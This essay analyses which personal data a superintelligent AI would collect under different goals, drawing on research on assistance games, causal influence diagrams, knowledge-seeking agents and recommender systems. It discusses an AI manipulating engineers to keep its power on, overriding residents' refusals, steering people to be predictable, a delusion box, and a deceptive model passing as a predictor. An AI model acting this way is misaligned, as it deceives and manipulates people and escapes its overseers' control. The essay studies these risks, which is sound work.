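The system also may not know in advance who will matter. A night technician might notice an odd electricity bill, or a minister's decision might depend on what her husband tells her at dinner. This gives the system a reason to want to be able to look anyone up, but a reason to read everyone's file beforehand only if there would be no time to do so later.

### Independence from people

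The value of personal data also depends on how much the system still needs people. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. If so, persuasion, and the personal data that helps with it, would become less useful once the system has machines of its own.

Suppose residents who object to the paperclip factory can cut its power, causing a loss of 1,000 boxes a year, and data about them would let the system prevent half of that loss. The data is then worth 500 boxes a year. If the system builds its own well-guarded generator, so that the objectors can make it lose only 10 boxes a year, the same data is worth 5. A system that mines its own ore has no use for the scrap dealer's bank records, and one with robots doesn't need to persuade anybody to carry steel. A system that values people only as means should therefore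 want personal data more as it becomes able to use the data, and less as it becomes independent of people.

A system's need for data on people might not fall until late. It would be greatest while the system was trying to become independent, which might take years, and by the end the system could have copied most of the city's archives. It might keep them, because storing them would take few resources and deleting them would gain it little. It would also have a reason to keep watching anyone who could build a rival. The argument that the need would fall doesn't apply to a system whose goal refers to people. The system that serves the residents needs to know what they want however many robots it has, and the one that must predict their behaviour can't replace them with machines.

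A system's loss of interest in people's data would not be good for them either. If a paperclip maker no longer needed to know anything about the residents, it would no longer need them, and it would have no reason of its own to leave them any steel.

### When data on everyone is worth more

Data on everyone is worth much more than data on a few people when the system's goal refers to everyone. With any other goal, this is true only if the data produces many small gains that add up, as with votes, or helps the system find a few people it can't identify in advance.

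Searching for a few unknown people requires the widest data collection, but not equally detailed data on everyone. Suppose ten of the million residents are planning to sabotage the factory, and the system has a test, based on a few facts about each person, that correctly classifies 99% of saboteurs and 99% of other people. It will probably flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The system would then want much more data on the people it had flagged, and have little reason to learn more about the other 990,000. It would have collected a few facts about every resident without asking, but left most of the archived data about them unread.

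## How would different goals change what it collects?

Whether the city's system should open a file depends on how the facts in it are connected to the system's goal. Researchers draw these connections as causal influence diagrams. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a rule for telling from a diagram which facts could be worth observing, without knowing the probabilities. If we change the goal and redraw the diagram, we can see which archives the system would no longer have a reason to open.

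### Which facts could matter

A causal influence diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. One node stands for the agent's decision and at least one for its utility. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. To test whether a further fact X is worth observing, we add an arrow from X to the decision and check whether this could raise the agent's highest achievable expected utility. This test works only for facts that the decision can't affect.

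According to the rule, X is worthless, whatever the probabilities, if

X ⊥ U given (D, O),

where D is the decision, O is everything else the agent observes, U is the utility that D can affect, and ⊥ means that the diagram separates X from U. In plain terms, a fact is worthless if, once the agent has its other observations, the fact can't tell it anything more about how well a decision would turn out. If the diagram doesn't separate X from U, then X would be valuable for at least some probabilities.

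Two variables in a diagram are separated when every path between them is blocked. Paths can follow arrows in either direction. If a path runs through a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C), observing B blocks it. If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B or one of its effects is observed.

Withholding one kind of data from a system can give it a reason to look for another. In one example from the paper, a university wants to predict applicants' grades. The example assumes that race affects grades only by influencing which high school a student attended, which in turn affects the quality of her education. Gender affects none of these. A system that knows the school therefore gains nothing from also knowing race or gender. If the university hides the school from the system, race becomes useful for predicting grades.

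The rule covers only a single decision, and whoever draws the diagram must know what causes what. It also doesn't measure how much an observation is worth. A diagram would contain an open path from the wire test's result to the number of paperclips, even though the test, which was right 60% of the time, was worth nothing to the paperclip maker.

### The hospital forecaster

The hospital forecaster's decision is which number to publish, and its utility depends on how close that number is to the beds the city needs next winter. Suppose residents' health affects the need for beds only through certain totals, such as how many patients on each ward's books have lung disease and how many have heart failure. It makes no difference which residents they are. The diagram then contains the chain

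individual records → ward totals → beds needed.

If the forecaster already observes the totals, reading the individual records would not help it achieve its goal, even if it could read them all instantly and for free, because the records are related to what it predicts only through the totals.

Real totals are rarely that complete. If the hospital counts its lung patients but not how ill they are, the severity noted in each record affects the number of beds in a way the count doesn't capture, so the records regain some value. Counting patients by severity would remove that value again. But totals can become so detailed that they identify people. If a small ward has one patient with a rare disease, a neighbour may be able to work out who it is from the total alone.

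Some facts become useful only after the system has observed others. Suppose admissions rose last January, either because of flu or because of a coach crash. The crash won't affect next winter, so crash reports alone don't help the forecast. Once the system has seen the rise, though, they help it estimate how much was due to flu. In the diagram, flu and the crash both have arrows into the January total, so once the total is known, information about one cause is also information about the other. The list of useful data can therefore grow as the system collects more, although here it needs only the number of people injured in the crash, not their names.

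The forecaster would mostly collect aggregates: past admissions, the number of people in each age group, and the amount of virus in the sewage. It would collect individual records only where no adequate total existed, and might discard them after counting. It stops once it has published the forecast, because it has no decisions left that new facts could improve. The deadline also prevents the endless checking that Bostrom described in the agent whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips. If the health ministry wants a forecast every year, collection starts again each year, but the forecaster still has little reason to look at individuals. The main complication is that a published forecast may affect admissions, which could give the system a reason to steer them.

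### The paperclip maker

The paperclip maker can buy, build, bargain and steal, so its diagram has far more paths. It would want data on ore, electricity prices and the wear on its machines, in as much detail as its decisions require. Because its goal is open-ended, it would keep collecting this data as long as it had anything left to turn into paperclips.

Very few facts about the city are completely unconnected to making paperclips. A guard's high blood pressure could lead to sick leave, which could leave a gate unwatched and give the system access to a tonne of steel. The diagram therefore can't rule out the guard's medical file. The system would have to estimate the file's value, and most residents' files would be worth almost nothing. The rule excludes whole archives for the forecaster but hardly anything for the paperclip maker, so the resources needed to collect data matter much more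 for the paperclip maker.

The diagram also shows which people the system might want to influence. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, roughly, if it can serve its goal by using its decision to change that variable. Such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. For example, a message from the paperclip maker could affect whether an engineer cuts the factory's power, which would affect the number of paperclips. To write an effective message, the system would want to know what worries the engineer, whom she trusts and what she has noticed.

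The system would want this much detail only about people who could interfere or be useful. It might need to know nothing about a baker across the city except that he has no access to the power station. But he could get a job there next month, so it would have to keep checking who works where.

### Serving people whose wishes are unknown

The system that must do what each resident wants doesn't know at first what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. She knows those preferences, but the robot knows only how likely each possibility is. Stuart Russell, a co-author, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should be uncertain about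 human preferences in this way.

The robot's reward depends on the person's preferences, which it doesn't know. Evidence about those preferences is therefore valuable to the robot, even if nobody programs it to be curious, and the person has a reason to teach it.

In the paper's example, a robot makes office supplies for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If every value of θ is equally likely and the robot learns nothing more, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50, because 90 of either would be worth only 45 on average. If it knew θ exactly, it would make 90 paperclips when θ was above 5/9, 90 staples when θ was below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. This would be worth about 67.8 on average, so knowing her preferences exactly would add about 17.8.

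Before the robot acts, the person makes two items. If she makes two of whichever kind she prefers, the robot learns her preference and makes 90 more of that kind, for an average value of 67.5. If she instead makes one of each whenever her preference is slight, the robot can also tell when to make 50 of each, and the average rises to 67.8. The robot then learns everything it needs to know about her for its decision from her choice among three actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting as if the robot weren't there is generally not the best way to teach it.

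A cooperative person may be able to convey even complicated wishes with very little data. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies assistance games with about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier work had used around ten or fewer. If the goals were all equally likely, about 1,330 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one, and the answers would take up as much storage as two lines of text.

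But people can't answer such questions perfectly, and often don't know what they want until they see it. A woman planning her father's funeral may be unable to say what would comfort her. Her letters to him or her late-night conversations with her sister might reveal it. This system may therefore seek the most intimate data. Ward totals can't replace such data, because the system's utility includes each resident's satisfaction.

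The AI wouldn't have to keep the letters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot in their game can act optimally using only the current situation and the probability of each possible set of preferences. It could delete the evidence after updating those probabilities. This would protect the woman less than it seems, because the probabilities are a detailed profile of what she wants, and the GDPR counts inferences about her as personal data. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person can calculate the robot's beliefs about her because both of them know the probabilities it started with. A resident couldn't calculate a superintelligence's beliefs about her without its help.

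Data collection might also never end. Preferences in the 2016 model are fixed, so the robot could eventually finish learning them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows them to change in every round, which makes old evidence less reliable. The paper still assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is set before the game starts, so the assistant can't alter it. But a system that ran much of a city would almost certainly affect what people wanted there.

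A system that serves many people has another reason to watch them, which is to check whether they are honest about what they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs, and warn that people may strategically mislead it about their preferences. They examine how much this problem shrinks when people can mislead the robot only by choosing options they like less. A system in our city might check people's claims more directly. If a man said he needed a quiet street more than anyone else, it could use recordings from his flat to check how loudly he plays music.

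### When residents object to being watched

The system that serves residents has one restraint that the paperclip maker lacks, because it must also count their wish to be left alone. Suppose reading a woman's diary would let the system improve her life by 3 units, but there is a 40% chance that she would mind enough to lose 10. Reading it without asking is worth 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 on average. The system should ask first, because even if asking bothers her by 0.1, reading only with her consent is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 on average.

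However, a system that asks permission may not accept a refusal. If it adds up gains and losses, it would read a resident's diary against her wishes when she would lose only 2 units and the gain was larger. It would also read the diary if she would lose 10 but doing so would help it improve the lives of twenty neighbours by 1 unit each. It would leave the diary alone if its goal treated her refusal as a veto instead of as one loss among others. "Do what each resident wants" could mean either, and the two readings lead to very different amounts of surveillance.

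The system could also test its plans on a detailed model of the woman instead of continuing to watch her. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a simulation detailed enough to be conscious could suffer. He calls such harm "mind crime" and imagines a superintelligence creating vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then destroying them once they were no longer useful.

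This worry depends on whether a computer simulation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute, and on whether useful predictions require that much detail. Park and colleagues predicted people's survey answers by giving a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with them, which doesn't involve simulating a brain. The danger is greatest when a system needs to know exactly how one person would react to something she has never experienced. Serving the residents wouldn't necessarily protect the simulations, because a goal that refers only to residents gives no weight to what their copies want. The paperclip maker could also have a use for simulated engineers, and its goal would give no weight to their welfare.

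### Benevolence and domination

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would not be free even if the system accepted every refusal and harmed nobody, including simulated people. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, meaning that nothing forces him to take account of her interests as she sees them. Under this theory, a system with that power would dominate people even if it never interfered.

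Sparrow considers the reply, which he links to Russell, that an AI system could act as an executive that carries out people's decisions instead of deciding what is good for them. He answers that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. He thinks people couldn't do this to a superintelligence, so they would depend on its continuing goodwill.

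Sparrow's argument is about power in general and applies directly to data access. A caretaker with a master key has some power over the people in his building even if he never opens a door. A system that could read every message could also identify anyone planning to resist it, which would make its decisions harder to contest. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye as equals, and Sparrow doubts that looking into a superintelligence's cameras would give anyone that assurance.

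This argument's weak point is its assumption that no human institution could check the system. If separate organisations held the archives and could refuse it access, or if residents could reliably switch it off, people could contest its power. Sparrow accepts that freedom would survive if the system's design made it incapable of wanting to act against people's interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

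Even if he is right, a benevolent system wouldn't necessarily collect more data. His argument gives residents a reason to deny it access no matter how well it behaves. If enough of them agreed, a system that did what they wanted would have to give up the archives.

### When the principal wants the data

The data an obedient system collects depends on its principal's goals, because the system has no reason of its own to watch anyone. The same system could therefore be harmless under one principal and intrusive under another.

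Companies that earn money from people's attention have a continuing reason to collect behavioural data. Another example from Everitt and colleagues is an algorithm that chooses posts for a user in order to maximise clicks. Her opinions affect what she clicks on, so data about her helps the algorithm choose posts, and there is always another post to choose. The posts can also change her opinions, which gives the algorithm an instrumental control incentive, meaning a reason to influence her opinions as a way to get more clicks. If emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, the algorithm may get more clicks by showing her posts that provoke strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues describe a different objective that would remove this incentive, but the company would have to choose to adopt it.

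How much data an obedient system collects depends on its orders. In our city, the system works for a government that wants to find its critics, so it would collect messages, donations, reading habits and records of who met whom. As in the search for saboteurs at the factory, it would need some data on everyone and much more on anyone it came to suspect. It would never finish, because a loyal resident might turn against the government after the next tax rise. If the government asked only for the names of everyone who had signed a particular petition, the system could finish by reading one document.

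A principal may also want universal surveillance to protect people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that somebody discovers an easy way for individuals to cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, which in our city means at least one resident on average. Halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many it would take to destroy civilisation, and with some technologies one might be enough.

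Protection would therefore require what Bostrom calls preventive policing, in which states monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

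He isn't recommending this unconditionally. He acknowledges that he says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of such policing and that a full evaluation would have to include them. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying the strength of the argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If dangerous technologies usually need rare materials or large teams, a state can watch those materials and teams instead of everybody. Watching everybody would also let the state find its critics, and nothing in the technology would prevent a later government from using it for that.

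### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disagreed about who sets the limits on Claude's use. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the department insisted that it must be free to use technology it acquires for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

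Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as not requiring hostile intent. The majority pointed out that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use.

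The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial motive. The appeals court's majority attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

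Both rulings were about the designation, not about whether the government may carry out mass surveillance. The department's demand for every lawful use also doesn't prove that it planned to watch the whole population. But the dispute shows that a powerful principal may refuse to let a supplier restrict what its system is used for, and may regard the system's own refusals as a security risk. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Congress has failed to pass adequate privacy safeguards, so Americans depend on private companies to decide which surveillance to assist. If a system simply obeys, its own values add no protection beyond the law and those companies' restrictions.

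### Goals matter more than intelligence

The four versions of the city's system are equally intelligent and have the same abilities, so the large differences in the data they collect must come from their goals.

| Goal | Can the system finish? | Whose individual data matters? | Do people's objections count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | No | People who could help or interfere | No |
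| Forecast next winter's hospital beds | Yes | Almost nobody's, if the totals are good | No |
| Do what each resident wants | Not while wishes change | Everyone's | Yes, as a cost or a veto |
| Find the government's critics | No | Everyone's at first, then the suspects' | Only if the government says so |

A superintelligent AI would be most likely to collect data widely if its success depended on particular people, so that population averages weren't enough. This applies to goals that refer to every resident and to goals that a single unknown person could defeat, such as preventing any act of mass destruction. Preventing such an act may require watching everyone constantly if there would be too little time to react once a threat appeared.

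Whether a goal can be finished mainly affects how long a system collects data. A goal with an end point can still require a lot of personal data. An order to find one fugitive by Friday could lead a system to search every phone in the city, though it would have no reason to continue once it had found him. An open-ended goal doesn't require personal data if people don't affect progress toward it.

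A system that is indifferent to people's wishes also won't necessarily collect data widely. The forecaster gives no weight to privacy, but it has little use for private files. The system that serves residents has the most to learn from their diaries, even though it takes their wishes into account. Respect for objections matters most when a system's goal gives it a strong reason to look at private data.

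Greater intelligence can't make data useful if the diagram separates that data from the goal. Everitt and colleagues' rule compares the best possible policies with and without an observation, so it applies even to a perfect reasoner. If ward totals block every path from individual records to the number of beds, those records are as useless to a superintelligent forecaster as they are to a simple program.

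Intelligence might still change what a system collects, because a more capable system could find useful data that its designers had missed. For instance, it might find that residents' grocery orders predict a wave of flu before the hospital's totals do. It could just as well learn more from the totals and need fewer other records. Greater ability would also make it easier to collect data secretly and overcome resistance, which matters a great deal if the system's goal gives it a reason to do so.

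Wide collection doesn't require a superintelligence. Bostrom thought in 2019 that a state that fully used existing technology could protect itself against a considerable share of the threats from individuals that he describes. A government that wanted to find all its critics could use thousands of quite limited programs, each reading one street's messages.

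## What if prediction or knowledge is itself the goal?

The paperclip maker and the hospital forecaster can ignore any fact that wouldn't change what they do. The fifth version of the city's system must predict all of the residents' behaviour as accurately as possible, whether or not anyone has a use for the predictions. It must therefore predict even what a retired bus driver will have for lunch. This goal seems most likely to lead to total data access. However, there are ways to make forecasts come true besides gathering data, and a system trained to predict may not have prediction as a goal.

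### Trained to predict

Language models start out as predictors. In training, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in an existing text. If it gives the actual next word a probability of 1/4, its penalty is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. With a probability of 1/2, the penalty would be 1 bit. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model to give that word a higher probability. After trillions of such steps, the model predicts text extremely well.

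A model can learn to predict text without wanting to predict well. The training texts stay the same whatever the model does, so it can't lower its penalty by looking for more data or by getting people to write more predictably, and training never reinforces attempts to do so. Similarly, the weather model GraphCast forecasts well because of its training, but it doesn't try to build weather stations to get more data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor that isn't an agent relies on this difference between predicting well and having prediction as a goal.

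*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) studies how people could use a very powerful predictor to reduce the dangers of AI, for example by asking it what would probably happen under some condition. One risk the paper lists is that the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent. Good predictions in training couldn't rule this out, because an agent that wanted to pass for a predictor would also predict well. The training procedure gives us no reason to expect that the model wants to predict, but it doesn't prove that the model has no desires.

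A predictor can also produce an agent's behaviour without having the agent's goals. If you ask it to continue a detective's notes, it may write a request for the suspect's phone records, because detectives write such requests. Software that carries out whatever the model writes would fetch the records. Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning a predictor on a good outcome helps mainly when the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. Otherwise, it might predict what that superintelligence would write.

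A predictive model that imitates an agent may be bad at gathering information even when it needs some. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a game in which a model must open a padlock with a 15-bit code. The model was trained on recordings of experts who knew the combination and entered it correctly the first time. It didn't have access to the combination, but its training data contained only correct entries, so it behaved as if its own entry were correct. An agent trying to open the lock would have tested other combinations. If it were unsure about only the last five bits, it would need at most 32 attempts. Further training on the model's own simulated play reduced the problem, so a predictor can become more like an agent when engineers train it on the results of its own actions.

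### Agents that want to know

In 2011, Laurent Orseau defined agents whose goal is knowledge itself, and in 2013 he developed the idea with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two versions of these agents. Both start with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and a probability for each.

An *entropy-seeking* agent wants observations that it considered unlikely. If it observes e, it gains −log₂ P(e) bits, so it prefers whatever source will surprise it most on average. An *information-seeking* agent wants observations that tell it which hypothesis is true. Its expected gain is

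H(h) − Σ P(e) × H(h given e),

where h stands for the hypotheses, the sum runs over every possible observation e, and H measures uncertainty in bits. In other words, the gain is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the world.

Orseau and Mark Ring also described a *prediction-seeking* agent in 2011, which values correct forecasts of its next observation. For simplicity, suppose it scores 1 for each correct forecast and 0 for each mistake.

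Suppose each of these agents can choose among three screens. The first shows a clock, the second shows a television that switches at random between eight channels, and the third shows a resident's front door. The agent knows that the resident leaves for work at the same time every morning, but thinks 7 o'clock and 9 o'clock are equally likely.

| Screen | Chance of a correct forecast | Average surprise | Information gain |
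|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Front door, first morning | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Front door, later mornings | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The prediction-seeking agent watches the clock. The entropy-seeking agent keeps watching the television because the channels never become less surprising. Leike reports that this kind of agent works badly in random environments for this reason. The information-seeking agent watches the front door for one morning and then looks for something else it doesn't know. It ignores the television because all its hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the random channels.

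Of the three, the information-seeking agent would come closest to wanting every archive in the city. The test for brittle wire, which was right only 60% of the time, was worthless to the paperclip maker because no result would have changed its decision. An information-seeking agent would gain about 0.03 bits from the test and would take it if it were free. It would also value the residents' shoe sizes as long as it couldn't work them out from what it already knew.

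Even so, there is a limit to how much it could want to learn, because it can't expect to remove more uncertainty than it has. Suppose 20 bits would describe everything it doesn't know about each resident's fixed habits. For a million residents, that is 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Once it had learned them, a second copy of the archives would add no information. In practice, it would probably never finish, since people's habits change and it would also want to know what causes them.

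The greater danger is that the agent can't always learn what it wants to know by watching. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two possible worlds and only one action that would reveal which is real. In our city, the agent might think it equally likely that a certain nurse would stay with her patients in a fire or run. Years of ordinary recordings could fit both possibilities. Setting fire to the ward would give the agent the answer, which is 1 bit of information, and its goal gives no weight to the people who would be burned.

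Leike points out that knowledge-seeking agents can concentrate entirely on exploration because, unlike other agents, they don't have to balance exploring the world against exploiting what they have learned. That helps them learn, but it also means they have no other purpose that could give them a reason to stop. The definition of a knowledge-seeking agent also needs care, because in Leike and Hutter's example, an agent may fail to take the informative action if its probabilities don't add up to one.

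### Agents that want to be right

A prediction-seeking agent has a reason to make its observations easier to predict. Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the box as a function that maps the observation coming from the world to the one the agent receives. If the function always returns a blank screen, the agent can predict every observation correctly.

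Suppose an agent forecasts one observation a day, gets 60% of them right, and has 1,000 days left. It can expect 600 correct forecasts. Suppose it could instead spend the first 10 days searching for a delusion box, making no forecasts in that time. If the search has a 20% chance of succeeding, the agent can expect 990 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 673 correct forecasts, so it should search. The same is true for any chance of success above about 1.5%.

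Once inside the box, the agent would have no use for the city's archives. It would still need to keep the box running, so it might want to know who could cut the power or who was likely to open the door. The paperclip maker has the same interest in its overseers, who are only a few people.

Ring and Orseau argued that agents that seek reward or a particular goal would also choose the box, while knowledge-seeking agents would not do so consistently. Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that this is because an agent can often predict the output of a program it supplied itself, and then learns nothing from it. A box that generated every observation at random might still attract an agent that wanted surprise. Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written in formal language but are not complete proofs.

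His own remedy is to define an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent built to forecast real lunches would then treat a blank screen as giving no information about them. This works only if engineers can specify which part of the model represents lunches, and only if the agent can't gain by corrupting the model as well.

### Dark rooms and noisy televisions

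A prediction-seeking agent may not need a delusion box, because it could point its camera at a wall. Neuroscientists and philosophers call this the dark-room problem. It arises for the theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that brains work to minimise surprise. Critics ask why, if that is all brains do, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there.

Friston answers that surprise depends on what an animal expects. Animals have evolved to expect, in effect, food and warmth, so one that stayed in a dark room would soon find its own hunger surprising. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about animals, but it would be less reassuring in a machine, because designers would have to choose the expectations. An agent would have a reason to leave the room whether it expected to see people or piles of steel.

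Agents that look for surprise have the opposite problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 to make artificial agents curious by rewarding them for prediction errors. It soon became apparent that such an agent could get endless rewards from anything random.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues ran the usual thought experiment as an actual experiment. They put a virtual television in a maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel at random. They tested two agents, each with a different form of curiosity based on prediction error. Both learned to reach the maze's reward much more slowly with the television there, though in some long runs they eventually reached it consistently.

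One of the two methods tried to focus on the parts of the scene related to the agent's own actions. That should help the agent ignore flickering leaves, but not a television it can control. Other researchers have tried rewarding an agent only when its errors shrink, or when it reaches a place it has seldom visited. The 2021 paper proposes having the agent estimate how much of its error comes from noise that no learning could remove, and ignore that part.

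Burda and colleagues warn that an orderly process can also cause the trouble if a bad learning method, or a view of only part of the scene, makes it look random. For the city's system, people could be the noisy television. If it can't tell whether the residents' lives are hard to predict because of luck or because of missing facts, it might read file after file in search of a pattern that doesn't exist. A superintelligence would usually be better at telling the difference, but mathematicians have shown that no general method can establish that a long sequence has no hidden pattern.

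### Steering people instead of learning about them

A system whose goal is to predict what people really do can improve its forecasts by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. This can work even where no amount of data would. Making its own inputs predictable, for example by watching a blank screen or staying in a dark room, would not help.

Suppose a resident chooses her lunch from eight dishes by rolling a fair eight-sided die. The best forecast gives each dish a probability of 1/8. Under the measure of error used to train language models, the system's loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits each day. Ten years of receipts wouldn't reduce this loss, because each roll is independent of the others. But if the system buys the café and cuts the menu to two dishes, and she flips a coin to choose between them, the loss falls to 1 bit. With a single dish it falls to zero. If a million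 residents chose their lunches this way, the system could reduce its total loss by 2 million bits a day by cutting every menu from eight dishes to two, without opening any personal files.

For a resident who always orders soup, data is the better tool. If the system knows that she always orders the same dish but not which one, its first forecast also has a loss of 3 bits, but one old receipt eliminates that loss for good, and copying a receipt takes far less effort than buying a café.

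The errors in a forecast, like those in the Fragile Families Challenge, may come partly from missing facts or imperfect analysis, which the system could remedy, and partly from luck. The system can reduce the errors due to luck only by changing what people do.

Which kind of steering helps a system depends on how its goal measures accuracy. A system that minimises its average error per resident would do better if everyone kept to a timetable. Prisoners are easier to predict than free people, and dead people are easier still. A system that maximises its number of correct forecasts would do better with more residents, all doing simple things very often.

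Its designers might try to prevent this by rewarding the system only for beating a simple forecast. Cutting the menu to one dish would then gain it nothing, because the simple forecast would also be perfect. But the system would now have a reason to make people less predictable to others. For example, it could pay residents to order according to a secret code. Their orders would look random to everyone else, so the simple forecast would still have a loss of 3 bits, while the system's own forecast would have a loss of zero.

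In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, employees of a company with a powerful prediction machine begin to wonder whether it will favour self-fulfilling forecasts. One discussion compares the machine's inner workings to a market in which people bet on future events. A trader earns most by being right when everyone else is wrong, so he could profit by betting on something unlikely and then causing it. The story shows how many different things "trying to predict well" could mean, but it isn't evidence that training produces any of them.

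### Experiments on steering

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues investigated when a learning system would start to influence what it predicts. They consider a program that recommends articles. Its designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The program could improve its predictions by learning more about its users, as the designers intend, or by changing who uses the service and what they click on. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users and their clicks *hidden* if the program doesn't act on it.

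Researchers found that a change in the training method could lead a learner to act on a hidden incentive to make its users easier to predict. One such change was meta-learning, in which an outer procedure compares several learners and keeps the settings of those that did best over a longer period. A learner that happened to make its users easier to predict would do well later on, so the outer procedure would tend to keep its settings, even though nobody had told the learner to influence people. The researchers could prevent this in their tests by moving the learners between groups of users, so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

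A model that trains only on old texts can't improve its predictions by changing those texts. But companies release models, people react to them, and the next round of training includes what those people wrote and did. If engineers then select the models that best predict this new data, they may unintentionally favour models that steer what people write and do.

Similarly, a program that recommends posts to keep people engaged can do better by making its users easier to please. Carroll and colleagues tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose preferences changed according to what they saw. In one comparison, an unrestricted recommender scored 7.49 when the researchers judged its choices by the preferences users had acquired under its influence, but −0.08 when they judged the same choices by the users' initial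 preferences.

The researchers then penalised the recommender for shifting preferences in ways they considered unsafe. Its score fell to 5.28 when judged by the preferences users acquired, but rose to 6.21 when judged by their original ones. It lost some engagement but no longer depended on giving users preferences their former selves would have disagreed with. The users were simulated and had simple preferences, so the results don't measure how much real services change people. But the experiment shows that a system can score very well by its own measure while doing badly by the standards people held before it influenced them.

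### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk thinks a desire for knowledge could make a superintelligence safe. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because people are "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into the system, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

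Musk made the argument again in an interview with biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he said truth-seeking and curiosity were the most important principles for making AI safe. He argued that a curious AI would find human civilisation valuable to study, and that people living on several planets would give it far more to learn from than a dead universe. He expected it to treat us roughly as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and letting us live our lives.

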